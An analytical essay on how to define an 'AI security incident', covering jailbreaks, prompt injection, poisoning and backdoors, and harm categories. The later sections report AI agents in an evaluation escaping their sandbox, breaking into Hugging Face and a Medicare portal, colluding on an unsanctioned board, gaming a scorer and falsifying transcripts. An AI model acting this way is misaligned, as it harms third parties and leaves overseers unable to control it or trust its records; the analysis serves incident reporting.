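This includes the jailbreak, the injection, evasion and the disk error, and excludes the misdiagnosis, the bias at the bank and data drift. The definition could instead leave integrity as it is and require an attacker for every incident, but that would exclude the many accidental leaks and outages that security teams have always dealt with.

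### Whose purpose, and whose jailbreak

The new wording can be applied only if the system's purpose is defined. Bieringer and colleagues' form already includes the purpose, taken from the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. Including the sales materials is useful because a company that advertises a tool for every disease can't then rely on a narrower purpose in the small print after someone attacks the tool.

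Models with openly published weights are harder to classify. Suppose someone downloads such a model and trains it further on a home computer until it no longer refuses anything. It makes more sense not to call this an attack, because that person alone runs and controls the system, even though the change is outside the developer's intended purpose and NIST lists the technique, fine-tuning circumvention, among attacks. If they use the model to hurt someone, the event is an AI incident, like a fraud with a cloned voice, but no one's security has failed.

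Jailbreaking a company's hosted chatbot is different, because the user has bypassed someone else's restrictions on someone else's system. Even so, not everyone would call it a failure of integrity. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth category, misuse enablement, which covers attacks that circumvent restrictions on a system's outputs, including jailbreaks. The categories describe the attacker's goal, so similar prompts can fall into different categories. A prompt that extracts a secret system prompt compromises privacy, NIST's term for confidentiality here, while one that extracts bomb instructions is misuse.

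The combined definition covers only three properties, so a jailbreak must either count as affecting integrity or fall outside the definition. It seems better to count it, because the restrictions that the attacker defeats are a protective part of the system. The harm condition then excludes the large majority of jailbreaks, which are harmless, such as when a curious user gets a chatbot to swear.

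### Accountability, authenticity and reliability

Bieringer and colleagues define security more broadly than their definition of an incident suggests. They describe it as the preservation of "confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability, authenticity, and reliability of a system" and cite ISO/IEC 27000, but their wording differs from ISO's. The 2018 edition, which the Slovenian standards body republished as SIST (2020), defines *information* security by the first three of these properties alone and mentions the other three only in a note. The note also lists non-repudiation (the ability to prove that an event happened and who was behind it), which Bieringer and colleagues leave out.

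They also replace "of information" with "of a system". Information is accurate if it matches the facts. *Position: Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper by the same group, describes integrity as the accuracy and completeness of the system, and an accurate system is presumably one that gives right answers. The change therefore favours the reading of integrity under which malfunctions are security incidents.

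Bieringer and colleagues don't explain why the definition of an incident includes only three of the six properties, but they say they considered the triad because ISO/IEC standards share it, including standards specific to AI. The shorter list is better, as the effect of adding each of the other three shows.

Including reliability would weaken the definition most, because every harmful malfunction would again count as a security incident, even with the narrower wording of integrity. The 2018 edition defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. A diagnostic tool that is supposed to recognise Disease B and doesn't is therefore unreliable, as is a chatbot that gives a patient safe advice on Monday and dangerous advice on Tuesday.

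Authenticity means that something is what it is claimed to be. ETSI requires developers who share model components to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, so that recipients can check that the components are genuine. Integrity already covers cases where an attacker swaps a component for a tampered copy. Authenticity would add cases where the whole system is an impostor. For example, a criminal might build a medical chatbot, present it as a well-known hospital's and sell worthless treatments through it. The chatbot would work as its maker intended, with its confidentiality, integrity and availability intact, but it wouldn't be the hospital's. This is fraud using AI, and including it would undo the distinction between attacks on AI systems and crimes committed with them.

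Accountability is the only property in ISO's note that the 2018 edition doesn't define. It ordinarily means that an action can be traced to whoever took it. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts, which is useful in cases like that of the chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification of the system prompt. The modification was a loss of integrity. Without a log, xAI would have struggled to find out who made it, but Grok would have written the same things.

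Adding accountability would therefore bring in few events under the repaired wording, which requires the compromise itself to lead to the harm. The main exception is when a person can't challenge an AI system's decision, such as a refusal of benefits, because nobody recorded how the system reached it. This may well violate the person's rights, but it is a record-keeping failure that AI incident reporting covers without a security criterion.

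### Flaws in a model and flaws in the software beneath it

AI models run on ordinary software, which has bugs. *Position: Mind the Gap* gives the example of CVE-2023-25661, a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building and running neural networks, and says that it could have implications for models and AI systems. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, a malformed input to a common layer called Convolution3DTranspose makes an internal check fail and crashes the program. An attacker who can get such an input to that layer can take down a service that depends on it. The flaw affects TensorFlow versions before 2.11.1, and upgrading fixes it.

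Swapping parts is a good way to locate a flaw like this. The malformed input still crashes the same network with different weights loaded, so the weights aren't the problem. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the altered image will usually still fool the model when the same weights run on a different library. The weakness lies in what the model learned, so upgrading the library won't remove it.

The TensorFlow flaw and an energy-latency attack can both make a service unavailable. The flaw depends on a programming error, which an engineer can correct once for everyone, but an energy-latency attack can use valid input and work even when the code is correct, so the operator has to limit what each user can request.

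NIST draws a similar line in its taxonomy, which covers attacks on machine learning and leaves attacks on the platforms where AI systems run to traditional cybersecurity. The combined definition can't leave out platform attacks, because it refers to AI *systems*, which include the software around the model. If someone uses the TensorFlow flaw to crash a hospital's scan reader and a patient is harmed as a result, the event is an AI security incident. Excluding it would make little sense to the hospital, which loses its scan reader whether the attacker targets the model or the software around it.

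Whether a problem lies in the software or the data affects who should receive the report. A report on the TensorFlow flaw should reach everyone who runs an old version, whatever their models do, and they can tell from the version number alone whether they are at risk. If training data was poisoned, the report should go to everyone who trained on the same data, regardless of their software. Bieringer and colleagues' form therefore has separate fields for data, weights and code.

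Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. NIST traces it to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text separately from the command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate data from instructions, so the weakness is in the model, although developers can limit the damage in software, for instance by removing an assistant's permission to send email. A CVE number doesn't show which category an incident belongs to, since EchoLeak, which used prompt injection, also has one.

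Some software flaws also carry over into the model. NIST notes that an attacker who controls the source code of a training algorithm, including third-party libraries, can use it to plant a backdoor. If the developer later finds and replaces the malicious library, ordinary software scans will come back clean, but the models already trained with it will still have the backdoor in their weights.

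## Whether there must be an attacker, and whether the AI must be the target

An AI system can lose its security without an attack, for example when an employee leaves a server open or a failing disk corrupts a model's weights. The definition that Bieringer and colleagues propose covers both cases as written, because it doesn't specify who or what must affect the system's security.

Much of the text around the definition assumes an attacker, though. Bieringer and colleagues use the reporting form's intent field to confirm that an event counts, and their example of a "no" answer is the missed Disease B. They also write that unethical uses of AI differ fundamentally from AI security incidents "due to the absence of an attacker". Their earlier paper, *Position: Mind the Gap* (August 2025), limited the term to incidents caused by attacks.

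A table in *When it comes to AI incidents*, the post on the OECD's AI website, rests on the same assumption. It sorts six cases into "Non-security AI Incidents", which are "Accidental", and "AI Security Incidents", which are "Intentional (caused by an attacker)", so an accident that breaches security fits neither group. The accidental cases include a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, which led officials to fine an unrelated person. The intentional cases include the theft from the trading agent AIXBT.

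Someone reporting an accidental leak therefore finds that the definition includes it but the form suggests it doesn't belong. To remove the contradiction, either the definition could require that an AI system's security "is affected by an attack", or the form could stop using intent to decide what counts as an incident.

### The argument for requiring an attacker

The post doesn't argue for such a clause directly, but it contains the premises for one:

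1. A report of an attack needs information that a report of an accident doesn't.
2. Publishing the details of an attack can help the next attacker.
3. An attack calls for different remedies.

Events with an attacker would then need their own category, and "AI security incident" would be the natural name for it.

The post uses facial recognition as an example of why information is needed. A system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human may harm them. But if a homeowner uses the same cameras for security, people might also alter their own features to avoid detection. The risk to other homeowners depends on how easy the disguise is, how many people know about it and which other products share the camera's components. Someone investigating the original failure has little reason to ask about disguises. The post adds that requiring detailed attack documentation can also do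 damage, because it makes the important facts harder to find in a report about a robot injury or a human rights violation.

The point about disclosure comes from ordinary cybersecurity. If attackers already know about a vulnerability, the vendor should warn everyone, but if hardly anyone knows, it is usually better to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Accidents seldom involve this choice. For example, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old, and publishing a full account of that incident does not help anyone carry out an attack.

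Attacks on AI need special handling, but the usual practice of waiting for a patch won't always work because, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, many weaknesses of AI models have no fix. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which gives providers time to restrict access or add other defences.

Remedies differ because attackers adapt. If engineers retrain the traffic camera on pictures of pedestrians, the pedestrians won't change their clothes in response, but someone who wants to fool the camera will look for whatever the engineers left out. Bieringer and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers respond to each defence by searching for inputs it doesn't cover.

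All three premises seem broadly right. However, they support adding questions to the form that apply only when there is an attacker, which doesn't require changing the definition. The post itself recommends extending the OECD's framework in this way. The premises are also true of some events that have no attacker.

### A leak caused by a wrong setting

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for people in debt. During an update, an engineer changes a storage setting by mistake, and for four days anyone who finds the right web address can read the users' conversations. A search engine indexes several hundred of them. A landlord looks up a tenant's name, reads about the missed loan payments and refuses to renew the lease.

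This is an AI security incident under both the 2026 wording and the repaired version, which requires the compromise itself to cause the harm. The conversations were part of the system and became available to people with no right to see them. Without the wrong setting, the landlord wouldn't have seen them, and the exposure plausibly violated the tenant's right to privacy. It is also an AI incident in the OECD's sense, because a chatbot service that publishes private conversations has malfunctioned. If the definition of an AI security incident required an attack, this would count only as an AI incident, because neither the engineer's mistake nor the landlord's use of a search engine was an attack.

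Yet the reasons for treating attacks separately all apply here:

- Other companies need to know which product, version and setting exposed the conversations, so that they can check their own systems.
- If the same setting is common, a public announcement tells blackmailers where to look, so the company should warn other operators privately first.
- The company has to correct the setting, get the search engine to delete its copies and tell the users, much as it would after a theft. The only difference is that there is no intruder to remove.

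The common factor is a weakness that other people could exploit, and an accident can reveal one just as an attack can. *When it comes to AI incidents* comes close to accepting this. It calls for clear ways to escalate an "AI safety incident" to an "AI security incident" because it can be unclear whether an incident is evidence of a *vulnerability*.

Requiring an attacker would also make the category depend on facts that hardly affect the response. If a blackmailer downloaded the conversations on the third day, the leak would become an AI security incident, even though the setting, the users and most of the remedies would be the same. The blackmailer's visit may also look the same as the landlord's in the server logs.

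The clause also wouldn't fit the rest of a security team's work. Suppose the company kept its payroll in the same storage, and the same setting exposed both. The payroll leak would be an information security incident, since ISO and IEC accept accidental causes, but the leak of conversations would not be an AI security incident. It would be hard to explain to the team why a leak must involve an attacker to count only when the data comes from an AI system.

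Even if a definition doesn't require an attacker, not every leak that involves AI is an AI security incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on press reports, lists a case in which peer reviewers for Australian government grants reportedly pasted applicants' work into systems such as ChatGPT. If the allegation is right, this too was a breach of confidentiality without an attacker. But the reviewers exposed the applicants' confidential information, not any held by the AI systems.

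### When nobody knows the intent

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026 before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had established that AI agents carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered them. It guessed that the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

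Anyone filling in the intent field that day would reasonably have described a criminal using an AI tool. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking part in an internal evaluation, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not need to know the attacker's intent to do any of this.

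In that case the answer took five days, but with training data there may never be one. Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour, and that poisoning aimed at one subgroup is particularly hard to distinguish from causes unrelated to security. If a credit model performs badly for the residents of one small town, an attacker may have planted misleading records about them, or the developer may have had very few records from the town. One of the "intentional" cases in the OECD post has the same difficulty. Searches on Google Images for "Jewish baby strollers" returned antisemitic pictures, *allegedly* because of a hate campaign, but a ranking algorithm might also have picked up such pictures without one.

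Requiring proof of an attacker would also reward poor record-keeping. An operator that keeps no logs will find few attackers, so it could truthfully report fewer AI security incidents than a competitor that investigates thoroughly.

Intent is still worth recording because investigators and the police can use it, but it shouldn't decide whether an event qualifies as an AI security incident. The intent field should accept "unknown", and reporters should be able to change the answer later.

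### The one place where intent decides the case

The traffic-camera fine is an AI incident because a wrongful fine costs someone money. It is an AI security incident only if any inaccurate output counts as a loss of integrity. It is not one under the narrower wording proposed for integrity, because the pedestrian neither altered nor manipulated the camera.

If someone prints a neighbour's licence plate on a shirt and walks past the camera every morning to trick it, the camera makes the same kind of mistake and the neighbour gets the fines. This is an AI security incident because it is a manipulation. The picture that reaches the camera could be identical in the two cases, which differ only in the wearer's purpose.

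So the definition requires someone's intent only when an input makes a system misbehave without changing anything stored in it, as in evasion, jailbreaks and most indirect prompt injection. For a leak, an outage or altered weights, an investigator can establish the loss first and look for the culprit afterwards.

The intent doesn't have to be malicious. A prankster who wants to make the camera look stupid manipulates it just as much as a vindictive neighbour does, and the person fined loses just as much money. The form's criterion of whether someone *purposely* targeted the system is better on this point than a test of malice. If the prank harms nobody, the harm condition excludes it.

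### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI attack" can mean that someone attacked an AI system or used AI to attack something else. *When it comes to AI incidents* separates the two and calls the second "offensive AI". Bieringer and colleagues exclude offensive use from their scheme for now. Excluded cases can still be recorded elsewhere, since six of the nine incident databases they compare include offensive use. One of the six, a collection of 200 deepfakes, contains only offensive use.

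The answers for the debt chatbot and the three cases from the post are as follows, with the narrower wording of integrity:

| Case | Was there an attacker? | AI system whose security failed | AI used as a means of attack | AI security incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked conversations | No | The debt chatbot | None | Yes |
| Traffic-camera fine | No | None | None | No |
| Face-swap fraud in China | Yes, allegedly | The facial recognition system | The face-swapping software | Yes |
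| AIXBT theft | Yes, allegedly | The trading agent | The same trading agent | Yes |

Only the facial recognition system matters in classifying the face-swap fraud. If the fraudster had fooled it with a silicone mask instead of face-swapping software, someone would still have manipulated an AI system into accepting a false face. If the fraudster had used the same software on a video call with a bank clerk, the fraud would not have compromised any AI system's security.

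In the AIXBT theft, the same system was both the target and the means of attack, so the thief didn't need any other AI. This will probably be common with agents, because an agent with access to money, files or email is useful to whoever controls it.

The theft is an AI security incident however the fraudulent prompts got into the agent's dashboard, because the dashboard is part of the AI system and someone gave it instructions without authorisation. The weakness was in the login if the thief used a stolen password, since the agent may have obeyed the thief just as it would have obeyed its owner, but it was in the agent if the dashboard was open to strangers and the agent should have refused. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to distinguish an exploit of the AI from a conventional cyberattack with the same target, since the two need different fixes.

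### The break-in at Hugging Face

No one stole or tricked the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

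Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the independent evaluator METR investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

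There was no attacker if an attacker has to be a person. But the ISO/IEC definition of an attack lists acts without specifying who must commit them, so an agent's break-in can count as an attack. The agents' behaviour was also purposeful. In one reasoning log that OpenAI published, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but considered it worthwhile anyway. Some other agents refused to take part.

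The agents' goal was a passing score on the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. The two investigations describe the motive somewhat differently even with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Investigators of human attacks seldom have comparable evidence.

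Knowing a human attacker's motive helps the police and helps other potential victims judge whether they are next, while knowing an agent's motive may show what went wrong in training. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, for the most serious ones, to investigate the "motives" and how training and deployment produced them. The intent field could hold this information if it allowed for an attacker that isn't a person.

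It is harder to say whether an AI system was the target, because the event involved two organisations. Hugging Face lost confidentiality when the agents got into its internal datasets and credentials. But a platform that stores and processes datasets is mostly ordinary software, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. For Hugging Face, this was a conventional security incident except that the intruders were AI agents.

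OpenAI's side looks more like an AI security incident. The agents gained administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines OpenAI used in its research. Wijk and colleagues also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. An AI system includes more than its models, so these machines and records plausibly belong to one, and their integrity was compromised under any reasonable definition.

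The causal link is also present, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without first getting round OpenAI's controls. The event therefore meets the repaired definition, provided that Hugging Face's losses are a listed harm. It does so in an odd way, since the AI system that lost its security also carried out the attack.

An agent's escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it, seems in itself to be a failure of containment and not a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The controls that the CIA triad describes, such as passwords and encryption, protect a system from outsiders, whereas a sandbox is meant to stop the agent from harming anything outside it. This reasoning doesn't cover what these agents did after escaping, when they took over machines and falsified records that OpenAI relied on.

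The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. If a human outsider had posted that message, security specialists would call it prompt injection. The narrower wording of integrity requires "someone" to manipulate the system, and it is unclear whether that includes another agent from the same developer.

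Security practitioners already use the term "AI security incident" while these questions remain open. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of chief information security officers reviewed, is described on its own page as an "AI security incident report". The description also stresses that no human directed the attack. This usage seems to count an event as an AI security incident because an AI carried it out, whether or not an AI was also the target.

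### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in by an OpenAI agent involved no comparable compromise on OpenAI's side. On 19 June 2026, an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

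The portal's confidentiality failed, and its integrity failed in a small way because the agent created a test file on the server. But the portal publishes statistics, and nothing suggests that it is an AI system, so neither failure meets the security condition.

That leaves the agent. Nobody stole its weights or read its private data, and it was certainly available. Whether it lost integrity depends on what integrity means:

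- If integrity means accurate output, the agent was intact as long as it copied the figures correctly.
- If it means freedom from unauthorised change, the agent was intact because nobody had changed it.
- If it means behaviour within the intended purpose, the agent lost its integrity, since OpenAI had asked for research and not for a break-in.
- If someone must also have manipulated the agent, it was intact, because by all accounts nobody did.

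The break-in is therefore not an AI security incident under the wording that works best for the other cases. It also can't qualify in the way the Hugging Face case does, because the agent seems to have had no need to escape from anything: a research task gave it a reason to be online.

This result makes more sense when compared with a variant of the case. Suppose a stranger had hidden instructions on a web page, and the agent had read them and attacked the portal as a result. The Australian government would have lost the same files, but someone would have compromised an AI system, and that compromise would have led to the break-in, so the event would be an AI security incident if the harm condition was met. The remedy would also differ. The developer can address hijacking by limiting which text the agent treats as instructions, but an agent that breaks in unprompted needs different training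 and tighter restrictions on what it can reach.

Services Australia couldn't have determined whether anyone had manipulated the agent, because only OpenAI had the logs that could show it. The agency didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI emailed it. According to Information Age's timeline, which is based on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Services Australia noticed the email the next day. If the agency had been required to classify the event before reporting it, it could not have reported it.

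The case still fits other categories. For Services Australia it was an ordinary information security incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is an AI incident or a hazard, depending on whether the loss of non-public statistics counts as a listed harm. The AI Incident Database includes it as Incident 1707. Neither of the first two labels shows that an AI agent crossed a security boundary without anyone directing it to.

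The Australian government's review of the breach recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of matters including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording covers an agent's break-in whether the target is an AI system or a web portal, and whether or not a person was behind it.

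Bieringer and colleagues leave agents out of their scheme for now, but they are working on an extension. In early 2026 they were collecting feedback from another 20 experts and classifying incidents involving agents from a list kept by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The extension could widen "AI security incident" to include break-ins by agents, or it could give these break-ins a separate label.

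A separate label seems better for attacks that AI agents carry out on other people's computers. The number of AI security incidents should indicate how well organisations protect their AI systems. If it also included attacks by agents, a reader couldn't tell whether a rise meant that the systems had become easier to compromise or better at hacking. An event can carry both labels. The Hugging Face break-in would get both, at least for what happened inside OpenAI, and the Medicare breach would get only the label for agents.

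## Which harms qualify

A compromise of an AI system is an AI security incident only if it leads to harm in one of the OECD's four groups. The definition describes each group in a single line, but Perset and Aranda's explanatory notes give the groups a broader scope than those lines suggest. The groups include harm to organisations, for example, so a company can be the victim of an attack on its own AI system.

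### Injury and illness

Group (a), harm to health, includes harm to mental health. Suppose someone hides instructions on a web page that a counselling chatbot reads, and the chatbot starts telling an anxious user that their friends despise them. If the user has a panic attack, this is harm to health even without physical injury. Group (a) also covers harm to "groups of people", which can mean people who live in the same place or share a characteristic. An attack that made a detector miss skin cancers in people with dark skin would harm such a group.

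Bieringer and colleagues use the OECD's wording in their definition, but the harm field on their reporting form has its own list. It includes physical health, financial loss, physical objects, intangible property, infrastructure, the natural environment, and rights and democratic norms, but not mental health. The field should include mental health, because someone who filled in the form without checking the definition might otherwise report that a chatbot that harmed a user's mental health had harmed nobody.

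### Critical infrastructure

Group (b) covers disruption to the running of critical infrastructure. Perset and Aranda note that some jurisdictions include non-physical functions, such as the financial and electoral systems. Suppose an attacker crashes the AI system that a county uses to check signatures on postal votes, and the count stops for two days. A country that treats elections as a critical function would classify this under (b). Other countries would classify it under (d), because harm to a democratic process counts as harm to communities. The attack qualifies either way, but it would appear in different groups in the countries' statistics.

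The reporting framework that Perset and colleagues published in 2025 includes a core list of critical functions, such as energy, water, healthcare, food, manufacturing, education, housing and supply chains. The list is broad enough that it probably covers most employers. However, the framework records only whether an incident is "linked to" one of these functions, while the definition requires disruption. Jailbreaking a furniture factory's customer chatbot, for example, is linked to manufacturing but does not disrupt the factory's production.

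### Rights and the laws that protect them

Perset and Aranda place reputational harm to individuals under (c), along with hate speech, misinformation and disinformation, which they relate to breaches of fundamental rights. They split intellectual property, placing authors' rights under (c) and industrial property rights, such as patents, under (d).

A case from September 2020 shows how manipulating an AI system can cause harm of this kind. Google Images searches for "Jewish baby strollers" returned rows of portable ovens, an allusion to the crematoria of the Holocaust. According to JTA's *A Google search for ‘Jewish baby strollers’ yields anti-Semitic images*, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online hate speech, found posts from August and September 2017 on the message board 4chan that paired such pictures with the phrase. Google explained that its system largely matches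 the words in a query to the words next to an image. Because no such product exists, the closest matches were hateful pages, a problem Google called a "data void". Bing had the same problem, according to the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable, and people later repeated the trick with "jewish bunk beds".

The institute's researchers thought that either a coordinated "raid" from 4chan or a widely shared meme could be responsible. The cause matters for the security condition, because only a deliberate attempt to fool the ranking is a manipulation, but not for the harm condition, since people saw the same pictures either way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 88* lists Jewish people and users of Google Images as the alleged victims and records psychological harm, so the case could qualify under (a) as well as (c).

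Probably few people had typed the phrase before the story broke. One of the researchers told JTA that the people behind such raids want media coverage because it spreads antisemitic terms. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the publicity, three years after the posts, but it would still count as indirect harm.

Group (c) also includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property. The OECD refers to "obligations under the applicable law intended to protect" these rights, but it isn't clear whether "intended" describes the obligations or the law. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the stated purposes of the EU's AI Act, so if "intended" describes the law, a provider that files a technical document late has caused harm. It makes more sense to ask whether the particular obligation protects a right. A rule that gives warehouse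 staff eleven hours' rest between shifts does, so an attacker who deprives them of that rest by tampering with the AI system that plans their shifts causes harm under (c). Bieringer and colleagues sensibly use separate fields for violations of regulations and for harm.

### Property, communities and the environment

Perset and Aranda include financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation in "harm to property", which isn't obvious from the definition. The theft from the trading agent AIXBT therefore counts as harm to property. So does a much smaller loss in a sample answer on Bieringer and colleagues' form, where the AI in a fridge malfunctions and users lose food and some devices. If an attacker caused the malfunction, the spoiled food would be enough harm to make it an AI security incident.

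Environmental harm includes pollution of soil, air and water, which could happen if someone manipulated the model that controls a sewage works. Harm to communities is the vaguest item. The notes give harm to democratic processes as an example but give no way to tell when a community, as distinct from its members, has been harmed.

In Perset and colleagues' reporting framework, reporters select one or more of seven types of harm, which don't match the four groups exactly. A reporter who selects "reputational" could mean a person's reputation, which is in group (c), or a company's, which is in (d). The field for affected stakeholders would show which is meant, but it is optional.

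### One attack, four kinds of harm

Suppose a clinic's doctors use an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses and can look up patients' records. Someone slips false cases into the supplier's training data. Some of the cases train the assistant to mistake the signs of a blood clot in the lung for anxiety. Others plant a backdoor that makes it print other patients' records whenever a message contains a certain phrase. After three weeks the clinic notices a problem and switches the assistant off.

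| Group | What happens | Facts a reporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Health | A doctor follows the assistant's advice and sends home a patient with a clot, who collapses two days later | What the assistant advised and when; whether the doctor relied on it; how much the delay worsened the patient's condition |
| (b) Infrastructure | The clinic postpones 300 appointments while the assistant is off | Whether the country treats the clinic as critical infrastructure; how long patients waited; whether other clinics could see them |
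| (c) Rights | Strangers receive the records of 41 patients | Whose records they were and what they contained; who received them; which laws protect them |
| (d) Property | The supplier pays to retrain the assistant, the clinic loses patients and the injured patient loses wages | Invoices; cancellations compared with a normal month; proof of earnings |

The violation of rights is the easiest to establish, because the reporter should be able to see in the logs which records the assistant printed and for whom. The injury is harder to establish, because if the doctor had settled on anxiety before opening the assistant, the patient would have gone home anyway, and the poisoning did not cause the collapse. For infrastructure, the reporter needs to know whether the clinic legally counts as critical infrastructure, as well as how many appointments were affected. The clinic itself switched the assistant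 off, but it did so because of the poisoning, so the disruption is still an indirect result of the attack.

Any one of the four groups of harm is enough to qualify, so an organisation could report one harm and omit another. For example, a clinic that feared a malpractice claim could report the cost of retraining but not the harm to the patient. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without legislation and reporting standards, companies have little incentive to acknowledge harms publicly, because doing so exposes them to legal and financial risk. A reporting form should therefore ask about all four groups, even if one already qualifies.

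### Tangible and intangible harm

Another way to classify harm is by how easily an outsider can verify it. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out a framework for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), based on experience of annotating about 100 AI incidents. They call harm tangible if it is material and therefore "observable, verifiable, and definitive". Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, although its consequences sometimes can. This division cuts across the OECD's groups:

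| Harm | OECD group | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | (a) | Tangible |
| Psychological trauma | (a) | Intangible |
| Damaged power grid | (b) | Tangible |
| Leaked medical records | (c) | Intangible |
| Stolen money | (d) | Tangible |
| Damage to a company's reputation | (d) | Intangible |

CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. One of their cases involved a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

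CSET's version of the framework for the AI Incident Database separates actual from potential harm only when the harm is tangible. Hoffmann and Frase found the distinction too unclear for intangible harm, and the reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. This is a problem for the OECD, which uses that distinction to separate incidents from hazards for every kind of harm. In the baby strollers case, it is unclear exactly when the hazard became an incident. The harm could have begun when the pictures reached the top of the results, when the first Jewish user saw them, or when that user felt distress.

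Harm categories also change between versions of a taxonomy. The AI Incident Database labels the same case as psychological harm under CSET's older taxonomy. The newer taxonomy has no category for psychological harm, and the database uses it to label the case as an intangible harm of "special interest", which covers harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, find such two-way divisions more flexible than longer lists when new kinds of harm appear, but prefer the OECD's seven types for reporting because analysts can learn more from them. An analyst can also use both approaches, applying the OECD's groups to decide whether a harm qualifies and the CSET label to show readers how much disagreement to expect about it.

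### Does almost every breach qualify?

A critic could argue that the harm condition excludes almost nothing, because nearly every breach harms its victim's finances or reputation. Even a company that leaves a model's weights on an open server for an hour has to pay someone to read the logs. It would not have spent that money without the exposure, so the exposure led to a financial loss under the but-for test. Every compromise that anyone investigates would then count as an AI security incident.

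The harm condition may exclude some compromises that do no harm, such as when a user gets a chatbot to swear and nobody at the company notices. But if it excludes only breaches that nobody looks into, a careless company will have fewer incidents than a diligent one. The condition also makes reporters name a harm and a victim, which is useful even if nearly every report passes, but a field on the reporting form could do the same.

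It is better to exclude the costs of finding out what happened and preventing a repeat, because an organisation can incur them even when nothing was damaged. Repair costs should count because they measure the damage. Under this rule, the open server is only a near miss, but the clinic's supplier has to retrain an assistant that someone spoiled, and that cost counts as harm. So does the loss of a contract after a developer's model weights are stolen. For damage to an organisation's reputation, whoever reports the incident should have some evidence, such as lost customers, and not just an embarrassing headline.

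The rule still includes some trivial cases. If an intruder changes one word of a system prompt and an engineer changes it back two minutes later, the case qualifies because the company has paid for a repair.

### How bad the harm has to be

The OECD sets no minimum level of harm for an ordinary incident. CSET likewise counts injuries as minor as scraped skin. A threshold in the definition would exclude the two-minute repair, but it would also exclude attacks that cause many small losses that add up to a large one. For example, someone might manipulate a shopping agent into overcharging 50,000 users by two dollars each, for a total of $100,000. The phrase "series of events" lets the definition count such losses together.

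A threshold would also need a scale, and nobody has an agreed one. Dixon and Frase list seven factors that affect severity:

- whether the people affected can get back to where they were before;
- how acute the harm is;
- whether it falls disproportionately on one group;
- how many people it affects;
- how long it lasts;
- how often it happens;
- whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out.

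They leave it to later work to decide how to combine these into a rating. This is difficult in a case like the clinic's, where one patient nearly died and 41 others permanently lost some of their privacy, because there is no obvious way to weigh one harm against the other.

The data is also poor. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found it hard to judge severity from the information in two public databases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents in 13 categories of harm, with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The ratings don't distinguish very minor harm from no reported harm in a category, because both count as Negligible. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events.

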